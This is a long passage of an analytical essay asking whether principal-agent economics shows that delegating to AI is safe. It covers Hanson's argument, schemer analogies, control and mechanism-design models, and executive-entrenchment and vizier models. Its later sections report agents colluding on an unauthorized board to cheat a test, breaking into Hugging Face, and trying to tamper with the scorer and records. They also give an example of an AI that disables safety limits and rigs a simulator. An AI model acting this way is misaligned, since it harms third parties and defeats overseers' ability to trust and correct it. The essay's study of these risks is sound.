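Nearly all the models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. In many stories about AI accidents, the principal doesn't. The microeconomist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that a model of this is easy to write. Suppose someone rewards a machine for reducing carbon dioxide, believing that the only way to do so is to capture and store the gas. If a chemical reaction would also reduce carbon dioxide but indirectly kill everyone, the reward gives the machine an incentive to kill everyone. Garrett suggested that economists pay little attention to such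 cases because the conclusion follows so directly. He warned against treating their silence as a finding that these incentives can't arise.

A few economists have modeled unaware principals. In one model, a worker can inflate short-run results at the expense of the employer's later profits, and the employer doesn't realize this. Unsurprisingly, the worker gains and the employer loses. Carlier and Davidson doubted that we would learn much about AI accidents from more models of this kind, because the main uncertainty is whether people will overlook a catastrophic action, and modelers have to assume the answer.

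The models also typically assume that contracts can be enforced. A standard textbook on contract theory assumes that courts perfectly enforce any lawful contract. Armstrong, who has pointed to rulers deposed by their own agents, objected that institutions might be too weak to enforce contracts with advanced AI. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that it's unclear how anyone would impose a fine or a social sanction on an AI agent. Carlier and Davidson thought the assumption was reasonable for AIs about as smart as people, or if powerful AIs enforced the contracts. They also expected people to stop using AIs they couldn't hold to an agreement, though one reader doubted that people would notice the problem quickly.

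Another reader thought that enforceability didn't matter, because people will give AIs goals instead of signing contracts with them. An AI with the right goal needs no court to make it pursue that goal. This is an advantage over hiring a manager, whose goals the owner can't set, but it depends on developers being able to instill the goal they intend.

Even where the assumptions hold, small changes to what the agent knows, or to how effort affects results, can completely change the best contract, so there is no general answer to how large an AI's rents would be.

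Rents are also too narrow a measure of harm. Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that he didn't expect unusually large rents. He expected ordinary rents to make AI systems collectively rich, and feared that they would later use their wealth to compete with people or fight them. If a manager saves up honest wages, buys a gun and shoots the owner, the shooting doesn't count as agency rent. Hanson responded that Christiano's original story was about machines that appear to help people while manipulating them, which is an agency problem and not just a change in relative wealth. Carlier and Davidson accepted that this was a reasonable reading of the story.

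Economists have a broader measure, "agency costs", which Michael Jensen and William Meckling defined in 1976 as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on giving assurances, and the value lost because the agent's decisions still differ from the principal's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this measure to AI agents and finds that the lost value can arise without any conflict of interest. This can happen, for example, when the principal can't write down the whole objective, or when the agent relies on a seller's web page that the principal never sees and wouldn't have trusted, and incentive pay can't fix either problem.

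### Hanson's replies

Carlier and Davidson wrote that Hanson considered the literature strong evidence against very high rents. Hanson corrected them, saying he had claimed only that the burden of argument lies with people who think the AI case is radically different.

This claim is much weaker, and easier to defend. Strong evidence would lower a worried person's estimate of the risk even if they had a good reason to think AI was different, whereas a burden of argument only requires them to give such a reason. They could point out that principals don't know what their AI agents can do, and that no court can punish those agents. These reasons make it a mistake to treat modest rents as the default, though they don't show that delegating to AI will go badly.

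Hanson also thought the review's objections were too generic, because critics can say of any theory that different assumptions might give different results. He argued that real principals are often unaware of what their agents can do, so economists would have had good reason to model this unawareness if it caused a large share of real agency problems. People who think AI is different would therefore have to either say that unawareness will be of another type or scale, or accept that modeling it would be a useful contribution. He added that a model can be useful even if its conclusions follow directly from its assumptions, as with supply and demand.

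Carlier and Davidson agreed that the more extreme AI scenarios involve unawareness on an unusual scale, and that this departure from past experience counts somewhat against them. But they thought such unawareness would follow fairly naturally if a large gap in intelligence opened suddenly.

Hanson is right that real owners don't know everything their managers could do and usually survive, but the four constraints protected those owners. Economists could leave unawareness out of their models and still describe most businesses well, perhaps because courts, dismissal and managers' own limits kept the unforeseen actions fairly harmless. If so, the literature mostly repeats the evidence from the human record and doesn't add a second body of evidence for the safety inference.

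Hanson's argument is weaker in an exchange with Wei Dai about models with boundedly rational principals and perfectly rational agents. Hanson had told Christiano that such models exist and don't show huge added rents. Dai was surprised and asked which models he meant. Hanson replied with a link to a Google Scholar search for "principal agent", and later with a narrower search and three papers. Dai reported that in all three papers either the principal was perfectly rational and only the agent was bounded, or both were equally bounded. Dai had also found no such model in the five reviews cited in Hanson's post. Hanson's claim could still be true, but he didn't name a model that supports it.

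### Hiring when you can't judge the candidates

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra tells a story similar to Hanson's but much less reassuring. An eight-year-old inherits a $1 trillion company and has no trusted adult to help. The child must hire a chief executive based on an interview or a work trial, without résumés or references. Some applicants are "saints", who really want to help. Others are "sycophants", who want to please the child in the short term or follow the letter of the instructions, and some are "schemers", who have their own plans for the company.

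The child could ask each applicant for a strategy, but would end up choosing the one that sounds best to an eight-year-old. Picking the adult whose decisions most resemble the child's own would probably ruin the company or reward someone for pretending. The child could also give several applicants temporary control and compare their results, but sycophants and schemers can make results look good during the trial.

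Hanson considers what happens when all the candidates become more capable, whereas Cotra considers whether the child can tell them apart. Both stories can be right, because greater ability makes a saint better for the child and a schemer worse. But Hanson leaves out that ability also helps a schemer pass for a saint, and Cotra leaves out the trustees, relatives and courts that protect most real heirs. Christiano added that if the king next door gets much smarter advisers, Hanson's young ruler has to rely more heavily on advisers too, and hands over influence just to keep up.

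Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, show when testing the candidates helps. In their model, an AI can pretend to be less capable than it is, but not more. The designer tests the AI and then decides which actions to permit. In one example, the AI's bias, meaning how far its preferred action is from the designer's, varies with its capability. If more capable AIs are less biased, the designer does as well as if she already knew each AI's capability and bias. If more capable AIs are more biased, testing doesn't help, and the best policy is to permit every AI the same set of actions. So smarter agents can be easier or harder to manage, depending on whether bias falls or rises with capability.

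The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two principal-agent problems in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to a summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the first is between the sponsors of an AI project and the engineers they hire, and is familiar though it may be difficult. The second, which Bostrom calls the control problem, is between the engineers and the AI. He thinks the engineers must solve it before the AI becomes superintelligent, because constraining the AI may be impossible afterwards.

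Most of the literature Hanson relies on concerns the first problem. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book, his own answer to the second is that AIs should be part of the institutions people already use to keep the peace. He considers this more important than whether the AIs have the right values. His answer relies on enforceability even more explicitly than the economic models do.

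The standard models may fit a satisficing AI principal better than a human one, because the satisficer might be about as smart as its agent and know most of what the agent can do. But knowing about a harmful action wouldn't lead it to stop the agent, just as the paperclip machine wouldn't switch off its runaway helper.

### Have newer models filled the gap?

Carlier and Davidson noted in 2020 that economists had only just begun to think about AI. Many more models have appeared since, but none of the main examples from 2025 and 2026 includes both a principal less rational than the agent and an action the principal has never thought of.

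*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that economists already have names and remedies for AI "scheming", in which a system covertly pursues its own goals. An AI that secretly misbehaves now is a case of hidden action, and an AI that behaves well until people trust it is a case of hidden information. The paper's worked example is a gold mine where the employer can't see how hard a worker digs. A bonus of $100 for a good find raises the employer's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. But the worker in this example can only work hard or shirk, not steal the gold. The paper also concedes that it isn't clear what a "contract" with an AI would be, and suggests treating public deployment as its start.

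Bergemann and colleagues come closer to filling the gap. Their designer doesn't know what the AI wants or which actions it can carry out, but does know the full list of actions that any AI might have. In the hotel example, the owner isn't sure whether this manager can pick the lock on the safe, but knows that there is a safe and that some managers can pick locks.

Some of their results are encouraging. In one example, a weak monitor sets the rewards for a stronger AI but can't see the state of the world that determines the right action. The designer can limit the monitor's choice of rewards so that the stronger AI always does what the human wants, even if the monitor is biased. This supports Hanson's view that a weaker party can manage a stronger one. It also suggests that AI agents may have an advantage, since raising an AI's reward need not cost money, whereas the hotel owner had to give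 up 15 to keep the manager honest. But the monitor in the model is perfectly rational, and the AI has to care about the reward.

Two other models have different gaps. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), the principal knows how the world works and the agent has a mistaken picture of it, the reverse of the case that worries people. *Friend or Foe* (2025) models a one-time decision about which patients to treat, made with help from an AI that is either completely aligned or completely misaligned. It leaves partial alignment, the usual condition of hired managers, to future work.

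*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a capable but somewhat misaligned agent may be worth using if its wider reach brings better opportunities. It also argues that a principal may be right to refuse an agent whose judgment it trusts if that agent's reach would lead to worse problems.

All these models assume that agents respond to incentives, and AI agents may not. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) treats this responsiveness as something to measure rather than assume, and notes that most existing contract models for AI cover a single transaction, not a lasting relationship. A comment under Hanson's post describes some early evidence from a 2023 experiment by S. Phelps and R. Ranson, in which agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. GPT-3.5 adjusted its behavior in a more nuanced way when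 the information available to each side changed, while the more capable GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its alignment training. Both models are now very old, but neither behaved much like the self-interested agent in economics textbooks.

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, drops part of the enforceability assumption. Each firm's owner knows what its AI agent is after but can't control how the agent uses its computing capacity. The agent has capacity A and diverts an amount b to an unauthorized task, such as passing an evaluation without doing the intended work. It chooses b to maximize

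m × Π(A − b) + f(b)

where Π is the firm's profit from the remaining capacity, f(b) is the agent's score on the unauthorized task, and m is the share of profit that people can expect to keep after allowing for a possible disaster that hits all firms.

Market prices limit how much capacity the agent diverts. When AIs divert capacity, firms want fewer workers, so wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, and because the agent puts some value on profit, it diverts less. But more total diversion also makes the shared disaster more likely. That lowers m without lowering the agent's score, so the agent has a reason to divert more. The economy can settle at a low or high level of diversion, and people consume much less at the high level.

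Individual owners can't prevent this by choosing more carefully, because each firm has only a tiny effect on the shared risk and takes it as given. Each firm's contract may look fine on its own while the firms together make a disaster more likely. Extra checking doesn't always help either, because if all firms check their agents more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which offsets some of the benefit.

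To gauge the sizes involved, Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible values. Their central estimates gave a single outcome with fairly little diversion, and shared risk added little to it, which fits Hanson's expectation. Their adverse scenarios gave much larger losses. These estimates are the AI models' guesses, not measurements of how much capacity AI agents divert in real firms.

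## How much of the safety of human delegation comes from managers' limited ability and drive?

Hanson's young monarch would probably do better with abler ministers, and most owners prefer able managers to dull ones. But all these managers are human, and people differ from each other in ability much less than a person may differ from an AI optimizer. People also get tired and comfortable. These limits on ability and drive could have kept owners' losses small without anyone planning it.

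### How far apart are the best managers?

Economists can estimate differences in ability from differences in pay. Gabaix and Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), modeled a market in which firms compete for chief executives. A more talented executive raises a firm's value by a larger percentage, so talent is worth more to a bigger firm. The biggest firm therefore outbids the rest for the best executive, the second biggest gets the second best, and so on down the list. In their main case, pay then follows this rule:

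w′(n) = C × S(n) × T′(n)

Here n is the rank of both the firm and its executive, w is pay, S is the firm's size, T is talent, and C is how strongly talent affects value. Under this rule, the extra pay for a slightly better executive exactly equals the extra value he or she adds. Pay and firm size are public, so Gabaix and Landier could infer the gaps in talent from them. They took the general shape of those gaps from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the very top of a distribution.

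In 2004, the median pay among the 500 best-paid American chief executives was $8.34 million, and the 250th-largest firm was worth about $25 billion. Suppose that firm could replace its chief executive, also ranked 250th, with the best one in the country for a year at no extra cost. According to the model, its value would rise by

0.5 × (1 − 250<sup>−2/3</sup>) × $8.34 million ÷ $25 billion ≈ 0.016%

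That is about $4 million. The top executive still earns 530% more than the one ranked 250th, because even a tiny percentage of a very large firm's value is a lot of money.

A simpler argument gives an upper limit without these formulas. If a firm declines to hire a better executive who would cost $25 million more, it must expect the hire to add less than $25 million, or 0.1% of the firm's value.

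The 0.016% figure has several weaknesses as a measure of ability. In the model, talent means the market's estimate of an executive's ability, based on noisy signals such as past results, and Gabaix and Landier think true talent surely varies more. The model also needs amending to fit the years from 1936 to 1970, when executive pay hardly changed. And it covers only people who have already reached the top, while a hotel owner hires from a more uneven market. Other researchers have found large differences among managers of medium-sized firms, and worse results at companies run by a founder's child.

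A bigger problem for delegation is that the figure only measures how much value a better executive adds while working under the usual boards and laws. It doesn't measure how much harm that executive could do, or how many actions they could think of that the owner hasn't. Two executives might add almost the same value even though one is far better at hiding theft.

So the estimate can't show whether greater ability is dangerous or safe. It suggests that large firms have never had the chance to find out, because nobody they could hire was far better than the rest. Hanson's claim that abler agents don't make things worse may be true, but the record tests it only over a narrow range of ability.

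### Managers who prefer a quiet life

A manager paid to maximize profit doesn't necessarily try to. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used a change in American law to study how managers behave when they have less to fear from takeovers.

In a hostile takeover, a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes, and the managers often lose their jobs. In the 1980s, many buyers borrowed heavily and planned to repay the debt by selling some of the company's assets. Between 1985 and 1991, thirty states passed "business combination" laws, which blocked such sales for three to five years unless the company's board had agreed beforehand. The laws made takeovers harder to finance, so managers were less likely to lose their jobs.

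Each law covered companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were. For example, two New York factories owned by companies incorporated in Delaware and California faced the same local economy, but Delaware's 1988 law protected only the Delaware company's managers. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare how such factories changed. They matched census records of individual plants with company accounts for 1976–95, which gave them 224,188 yearly observations.

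| Outcome | Change after the law |
|---|---|
| Production workers' wages | Up about 1% |
| White-collar wages | Up about 4% |
| Share of plants closed or sold each year | Down about 2 percentage points, from about 9% |
| Share of plants opened or bought each year | Down about 2 percentage points, from nearly 7% |
| Productivity ranking within the industry | Down about one percentile |
| Return on capital | Down about 0.8 percentage points, from about 21% |
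| Size of the company | No clear change |

These managers opened fewer plants and also closed fewer, although economists had often assumed that managers with a free hand would build empires. Closing a plant means layoffs and arguments with unions, while opening one means finding a good project and learning how to run it. Paying higher wages can help a manager avoid conflict with staff. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the average manager wants a quiet life, an idea they took from the economist John Hicks, who wrote in 1935 that the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life. The one exception they found was that administrative offices took on roughly a tenth more staff.

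Competition seems to limit this behavior. *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* (Giroud and Mueller, 2009) found that company performance fell after the laws only in industries with little competition, where wages, overheads and the cost of supplies all rose. Firms in competitive industries showed no significant change, presumably because a manager there can't relax for long without losing business.

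Other economists doubt that the laws make a good experiment. Karpoff and Wittry (2015), in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, point out that an earlier set of state laws gave managers very strong protection until the Supreme Court effectively struck those laws down in 1982. About 90% of the firms that the later laws covered had been under the earlier ones. Managers at these firms were therefore already well protected for part of the "before" period, which could even reverse a result. States also passed several other kinds of antitakeover law, many companies had defenses of their own, and some had lobbied for the laws that covered them.

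Karpoff and Wittry then repeated tests from eight earlier studies that had used the same laws. When they allowed for these complications, the effect of business combination laws lost statistical significance for four of seven outcomes. For firms with their own defenses, it was insignificant for all seven. They concluded that economists can still use the laws but should do so more carefully.

The seven outcomes include profitability and spending on new equipment, but not wages or plant closures. Bertrand and Mullainathan had repeated their main tests using only data from 1987 onwards, after the earlier laws were gone, and got similar results for wages, plant openings, plant closures and productivity. That answers part of the criticism, but not the points about lobbying and other defenses. The result for return on capital is weaker than the others, because it nearly vanishes when the analysis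 allows large and small plants to follow different trends. The quiet-life finding is therefore plausible but far from settled.

If it is right, laziness may have protected owners as well as costing them money. The hotel owner pays for the manager's quiet afternoons, which are part of the agency rent, but a manager who takes the afternoon off isn't using it to look for more repairs to postpone. When managers became harder to remove, the typical loss was small enough for owners to bear. Companies typically became somewhat less productive, and earlier studies put the average fall in share value at about 0.5%.

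This protection has limits even among people. The study describes the average manager, so a few may still build empires or steal. Competition leaves less room for slack, yet Giroud and Mueller found no sign that managers in competitive industries served their owners worse after the laws. Slack therefore can't be the only thing that keeps owners safe. An AI optimizer has no desire for free time to hold it back, unless its training happens to give it some similar reluctance to carry on.

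### The last bit of optimization does the most damage

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a simple model to explain why slack would matter so much. In the model, a person can change the world only through a robot. The person values several features of the world, but resources are limited, so getting more of one feature eventually means having less of another. The robot's reward covers only some of these features, and the robot keeps raising its reward until it can raise it no further.

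Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every feature left out of the reward ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could lower one of those features further and use the freed resources to increase its reward, so it wouldn't have settled yet.

Suppose a hotel owner cares about two features, this year's profit a and the condition of the building b. The owner's welfare is ln a + ln b, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit of either feature is worth less the more of it the owner has. a and b must add up to 10, and the manager's pay depends only on a.

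| Profit (a) | Building (b) | Owner's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 6 | 4 | 3.18 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

Raising a from 5 to 6 loses the owner just 0.04. Raising it from 9.9 to 9.99 adds only 0.09 to profit but loses the owner 2.29. An owner who needed only a = 6 would lose little from a manager who lost interest at that point, but would be ruined by an agent that kept going, even though both have the same incentive. Firms have plenty of experience with rewarding one task and getting less of another, but their managers rarely raise a that far.

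The damage also depends on how low the neglected feature can go. If something kept b from falling below 2, the owner's welfare could never drop below 2.77. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem shows that losses can have no such limit if pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad for the person. Then, however low a level of welfare you pick, optimizing an incomplete reward eventually takes the person at least that low if some neglected feature can fall far enough. This holds whichever features the reward includes and however the robot searches.

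The theorem assumes that the robot pursues the same reward indefinitely and increases it as far as possible. No hired manager has come close to doing that, because limited ability and limited drive each prevent it. We therefore can't learn much from the human record about whether the theorem's conclusion holds when its assumption is met.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe ways to avoid this result. One is to make the robot leave every unmentioned feature as it found it, although this is hard when the list of features is long and partly unknown. Another is for people to check the world regularly and revise the reward to cover what they currently care about most. If the robot doesn't waste resources, this guarantees some improvement as long as the robot changes the world slowly relative to how quickly people react. If the robot might waste resources, the only plan with a guaranteed result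 in their model is to switch it off immediately.

Owners already do something similar with managers, and managers' slowness helps protect them, separately from stupidity and laziness. Suppose the hotel owner reads the accounts every month and changes the bonus if the building looks shabby. This works if the manager can move a by 0.5 in a month, because the owner will see the trend well before b runs out. If an AI optimizer can move a from 5 to 9.99 in an afternoon, the monthly check comes too late.

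### Able enough to help

A manager who raises profit somewhat can serve the owner better than one who does nothing. If the hotel starts at a = 3 and b = 7, perhaps because the last manager spent too much on carpets, welfare is 3.04. Raising profit to 5 lifts welfare to 3.22. Raising it to 7 brings welfare back to 3.04, and going any further leaves the owner worse off than at the start. The owner therefore wants a manager who is able to raise profit to about 5 but not much further.

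In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a more general version of this, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". In their model, a designer can tell an AI only a limited amount about what the designer wants. They call a result catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold set no higher than what an agent acting in complete ignorance would achieve. Such an agent is useless but fairly safe. For example, a robot with random controls falls over and lies on the floor, while a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world to meet it.

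In this model, a fully capable AI avoids catastrophe only if its goal contains at least D ÷ p bits of information about what the designer wants. Here p is the highest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the ways the world might be. D grows as the results of pursuing an arbitrary goal get worse compared with the safety threshold. A complicated world makes p tiny, so the required information is enormous. But however little the designer can communicate, some goal and some level of optimization would let the AI do better than the ignorant agent.

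Marklund and colleagues give the example of an AI that maintains software for a power grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the software passes simulated tests. Most outages happen because the equipment shuts itself down to avoid damage, so the AI relaxes the safety limits and then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. Only a capable agent could do this, because a clumsy one would have trouble getting any change to the software accepted.

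The main version of the proof assumes that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other, but someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike another. Marklund and colleagues allow for groups of similar outcomes and argue that the amount of information required can still be huge, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalization for later work. Goldilocks' Law also shows that a suitable level of optimization exists but doesn't give a way to find it.

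Still, it suggests that hired managers may succeed because they happen to be skilled enough to raise profits but too limited to find the strategies that would ruin the owner. If so, we can learn little from their record about much more capable agents.

### How able AI agents are now

AI agents are already outside the human range in some respects. In January, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that the latest models could do all but relatively few of its test tasks. By June, METR (2026) reported that agents could complete some tasks that would take people weeks, and newer models have appeared since then. These tasks are mostly technical, though, and running a hotel involves a lot that they don't test.

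An AI can also run many copies of itself at once, which can lead to incidents like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on the work of three investigators who spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports in a summary post with the same title that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board between July 7 and July 13 to help each other cheat on the test, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from a single internal model.

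More than fifty agents posted on the board within a few hours of the first message, and within four hours they had a way of cheating that worked across the test. Some deliberately ended their own attempts so that the others could learn more, which rival managers would seldom do. These agents could coordinate easily, which Hanson lists among the things that make agency harder.

The agents' apparent motive bears most directly on modest goals. None had been told to maximize anything. Each had a task to pass, and the first agent to post had decided that its task couldn't be solved legitimately. Once the agents could cheat, they might have handed in their answers and stopped. But they kept working for days to make sure their answers would count, because they wrongly feared that the automatic scorer would disqualify any answer it detected as cheating. The most common reason they gave for joining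 the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. They rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

That behavior looks a lot like what Armstrong expected from a machine with a capped goal, which gains nothing from a higher score but can keep trying to become more certain that it has reached the cap. A hotel manager who had reached the year's target might worry about whether the auditor would accept the figures, but would be very unlikely to recruit 700 people to break into another company to find out.

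The incident is still only one case, and an odd one. The test was about hacking, which may have made breaking in seem more acceptable than it would have elsewhere. The investigators inferred motives from the agents' written reasoning, which may be incomplete. Almost all their data came from a single week, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded questions such as how well its safeguards had worked. But OpenAI has also described agents using unauthorized message boards during training since May, about two months before the break-in. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in August that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

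### Agents that stop early or fail

Today's agents are arguably still kept safe by their own limits, much as managers are. The February 2026 forum post that called current models satisficers matches what many users see, an agent that finishes the job and stops. Even in the July incident, about 500 of the agents on the message board didn't join the attack, and at least one refused because it considered the activity malicious. The agents also tried to alter the records of what they had done, but the investigators saw no case where they changed the original transcripts. The investigators could read the agents' reasoning afterwards and work out what had happened.

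These facts are reassuring about the present, but less so about the future. An agent that stops because it can't think of anything else to do will go further when it becomes more capable, while one that refuses because it objects to the plan might not. The July transcripts contain examples of both failure and refusal, and nobody has shown how the ratio between them changes as models improve.

When human managers fall short of maximizing, they usually do too little. But the two small models that had to keep two quantities near their targets sometimes failed by doing far too much, even though this lowered their reward. An AI's incompetence may therefore not provide the protection that a manager's mediocrity does.

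In one way, an AI is easier to limit than a manager. An owner can't reduce a brilliant manager's ability after hiring them, but developers can do roughly that with an AI. Marklund and colleagues mention two methods already in use: keeping a model's behavior close to that of an earlier version during training, and stopping training early. The softer maximizers that Heitzig and Potham propose have a setting with a similar effect. An owner who wants only 5% has little need for the strongest optimizer available and could choose a weaker one.

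Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that weaker optimization also loses some of the benefits. An owner with no nearby rivals can accept that loss, but competition may prevent others from doing so. Nobody had to choose how limited human managers would be, but somebody has to choose the limit for an AI and keep to it when a stronger system would earn more.

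## What happens when an agent cannot be dismissed?

An owner who picks the wrong manager can usually fire them, which limits the owner's losses in two ways. Firing a bad manager ends the damage, and the fear of losing a good job makes other managers more careful. With people the two effects go together, but an AI might be very easy to remove and completely indifferent to being removed.

### How often boards fire chief executives

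Boards of large companies seldom fire their chief executives. The finance economist Lucian Taylor, in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010), put the rate at about 2% a year in large American companies. Taylor's model could match such a low rate only if the average board behaved as though a firing cost shareholders at least $200 million. Most of that figure seemed to reflect executives' hold over their boards rather than any real cost of changing leaders. The true rate of forced departures is probably somewhat higher, because boards often let a failing executive retire or resign.

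A low rate of dismissal is hard to interpret, because boards may be too timid or executives may behave well knowing the board could fire them. Companies seem to have become only slightly less productive when state laws made hostile takeovers harder in the 1980s. But boards could still fire executives under those laws, so this is evidence about weakening the threat of dismissal rather than removing it.

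### How managers make themselves hard to replace

*Management Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) describes how managers can use the owner's money to protect themselves from dismissal, even without a new law. A secretary might design a filing system that nobody else can follow, and a plant manager might always have a project under way that nobody else could finish. A chief executive who is good at running railroads may spend spare cash on expanding the railroad when shareholders would gain more from a dividend. Shareholders would then lose more by replacing the executive, because the company has more railroad for a less capable successor to run.

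In their model, a manager's pay depends on the gap between what the firm would earn under this manager and what it would earn under the best available replacement. Once the firm has spent money on a project it can't resell, the board ignores the cost and compares the two managers. The manager therefore gains from any investment that widens the gap, including a bad one.

Suppose the hotel's manager is unusually good at selling conferences and wants to build a conference wing. If the hotel spends I thousand dollars on the wing, it earns 24√I thousand under this manager and 20√I thousand under a replacement. The manager is paid half the difference and owns a tenth of the hotel. The figures are invented, but the structure follows Shleifer and Vishny.

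| Spent on the wing | Earnings minus cost | Gap over a replacement | Manager's pay | Left after pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | 144 | 48 | 24 | 120 |
| 225 | 135 | 60 | 30 | 105 |
| 441 | 63 | 84 | 42 | 21 |

The hotel does best if the manager spends 144, but the manager does best by spending 441, even after losing a tenth of the money wasted. Once the wing is built, the owner still has no reason to fire the manager, because the wing earns 462 after pay under this manager and only 420 under a replacement, even one who works for free.

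Shleifer and Vishny assume that the board fires a manager only if it expects a replacement to increase profit by more than some amount C, which is close to zero for a vigilant board and very high for a passive one. An owner who wants only "enough" is lenient much like a passive board. If the hotel earns its 5%, that owner may never ask what another manager could earn. Satisficers are therefore likely to make poor use of the threat of dismissal, although they also mind less about the profit they miss.

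This kind of entrenchment has limits. The manager's pay comes out of the hotel's profits, so the manager needs the hotel to survive, and a manager who does badly enough still loses the job. Owners can also defend themselves by restricting investment, which is how Shleifer and Vishny use their model to explain why companies with plenty of cash still keep each division on a tight investment budget. Dismissal works imperfectly in firms, but owners can usually bear the losses.

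### Agents who removed their principals

Sometimes an agent outlasts the person who hired them. *Threats and Political Instability in Authoritarian Regimes*, by Shih, Zhang and Liu, mentions Steve Jobs, who recruited John Sculley from Pepsi-Cola to run Apple. Sculley came to believe that Jobs was hurting the company, its executives began to phase Jobs out, and Jobs left in 1985. Jobs kept his fortune and started another company, but rulers who lost to their agents often fared much worse.

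In a 2019 reply to Hanson's example of a young monarch choosing ministers, Armstrong cited monarchs who lost power. Edward V of England was twelve when his uncle and "protector" took the throne as Richard III, and Richard probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his main administrator deposed him. Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest, but he was 27 by then, which makes him an odd example of a child ruler.

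Armstrong added that advisers have deposed plenty of adult emperors, kings and tsars too. He thought Hanson had found mild agency problems because Hanson looked at economics, where strong institutions punish the worst behavior. In politics, agents have often betrayed their principals completely when they could get away with it.

A commenter objected that Armstrong's list of deposed child rulers proves little, because he had picked the cases for their outcomes. We need to know whether advisers deposed child rulers more often than adult ones. If the rates were about equal, a wider gap in wisdom between ruler and adviser wouldn't seem to matter much, which would favor Hanson. Armstrong replied that he had used child rulers only because Hanson did, and had chosen depositions because economists seldom list them among agency problems. The commenter accepted that depositions don't fit well into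 the economics of agency, but still wanted the relative rates, which nobody in the exchange provided.

Even a good count would be hard to interpret. It would have to measure depositions per year of rule, because a child king is a child for only a few years. With invented figures, if advisers deposed 5 child rulers in 200 years of child rule and 40 adults in 2,000 years of adult rule, the annual rates would be 2.5% and 2%, which are almost the same. Regents are also often relatives with their own claim to the throne, as Richard was, while hired managers have no such claim. And a child and a regent are both human, so the gap between them may be a poor guide to the gap between a person and an AI optimizer.

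Another commenter suspected that more capable agents mostly widen the range of results, with better successes and worse failures. If so, Hanson could be right that a capable minister is better on average, even though the chance of a catastrophe goes up.

### Why a well-informed vizier is dangerous

In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), the political economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin tried to explain why dictators so often surround themselves with mediocre people. They argued that the competence that makes a vizier, or chief minister, useful to a ruler also helps the vizier pick the right moment to change sides.

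A simplified version with made-up numbers shows how this works. Someone plotting against the ruler asks the vizier to join. Half of all plotters are strong and will win if the vizier helps them, and the rest are weak and will lose regardless. The vizier gets 30 for staying loyal, gets 60 for joining a plot that wins, and loses 60 for joining one that fails, because the ruler survives and punishes the vizier.

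A vizier who can't tell strong plotters from weak ones expects 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 60 = 0 from joining, and so stays loyal. A vizier who judges plotters correctly with probability q does better. When a plotter looks strong, joining is worth

60q − 60(1 − q) = 120q − 60

This is more than 30 once q is above 0.75, so viziers who are right up to three-quarters of the time are equally loyal. But a vizier who is right 90% of the time joins every plot that looks strong, and 45% of plots then bring down the ruler.

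Harsher punishment helps only up to a point. Raising the penalty from 60 to 300 moves the threshold from 75% to about 92%. But no penalty deters a vizier who can always tell which plots will succeed, because that vizier joins only those, and a deposed ruler can't punish anybody. The ruler could instead offer a bigger reward for loyalty, but the vizier would have to trust the ruler to give it once the danger has passed.

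Weak rulers have the most to fear from able viziers. If 60% of plotters are strong instead of 50%, the original threshold for the vizier's ability falls from 75% to about 67%, so the ruler has to settle for a less able vizier.

One of the two economists later called the model a "toy model" in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), and warned that such models are often no use for precise forecasts. The model still suggests that avoiding betrayal means accepting less competent subordinates. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) study how this problem grows over time. Repression makes a dictator safer from opponents but also raises the stakes of losing power, and a dictator with more at stake cares more about loyalty than competence. Eventually no well-informed subordinate can stop a terrible decision. They give Mao's Great Leap Forward and Pol Pot's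 collectivization drive as examples.

### Rulers who do better alone

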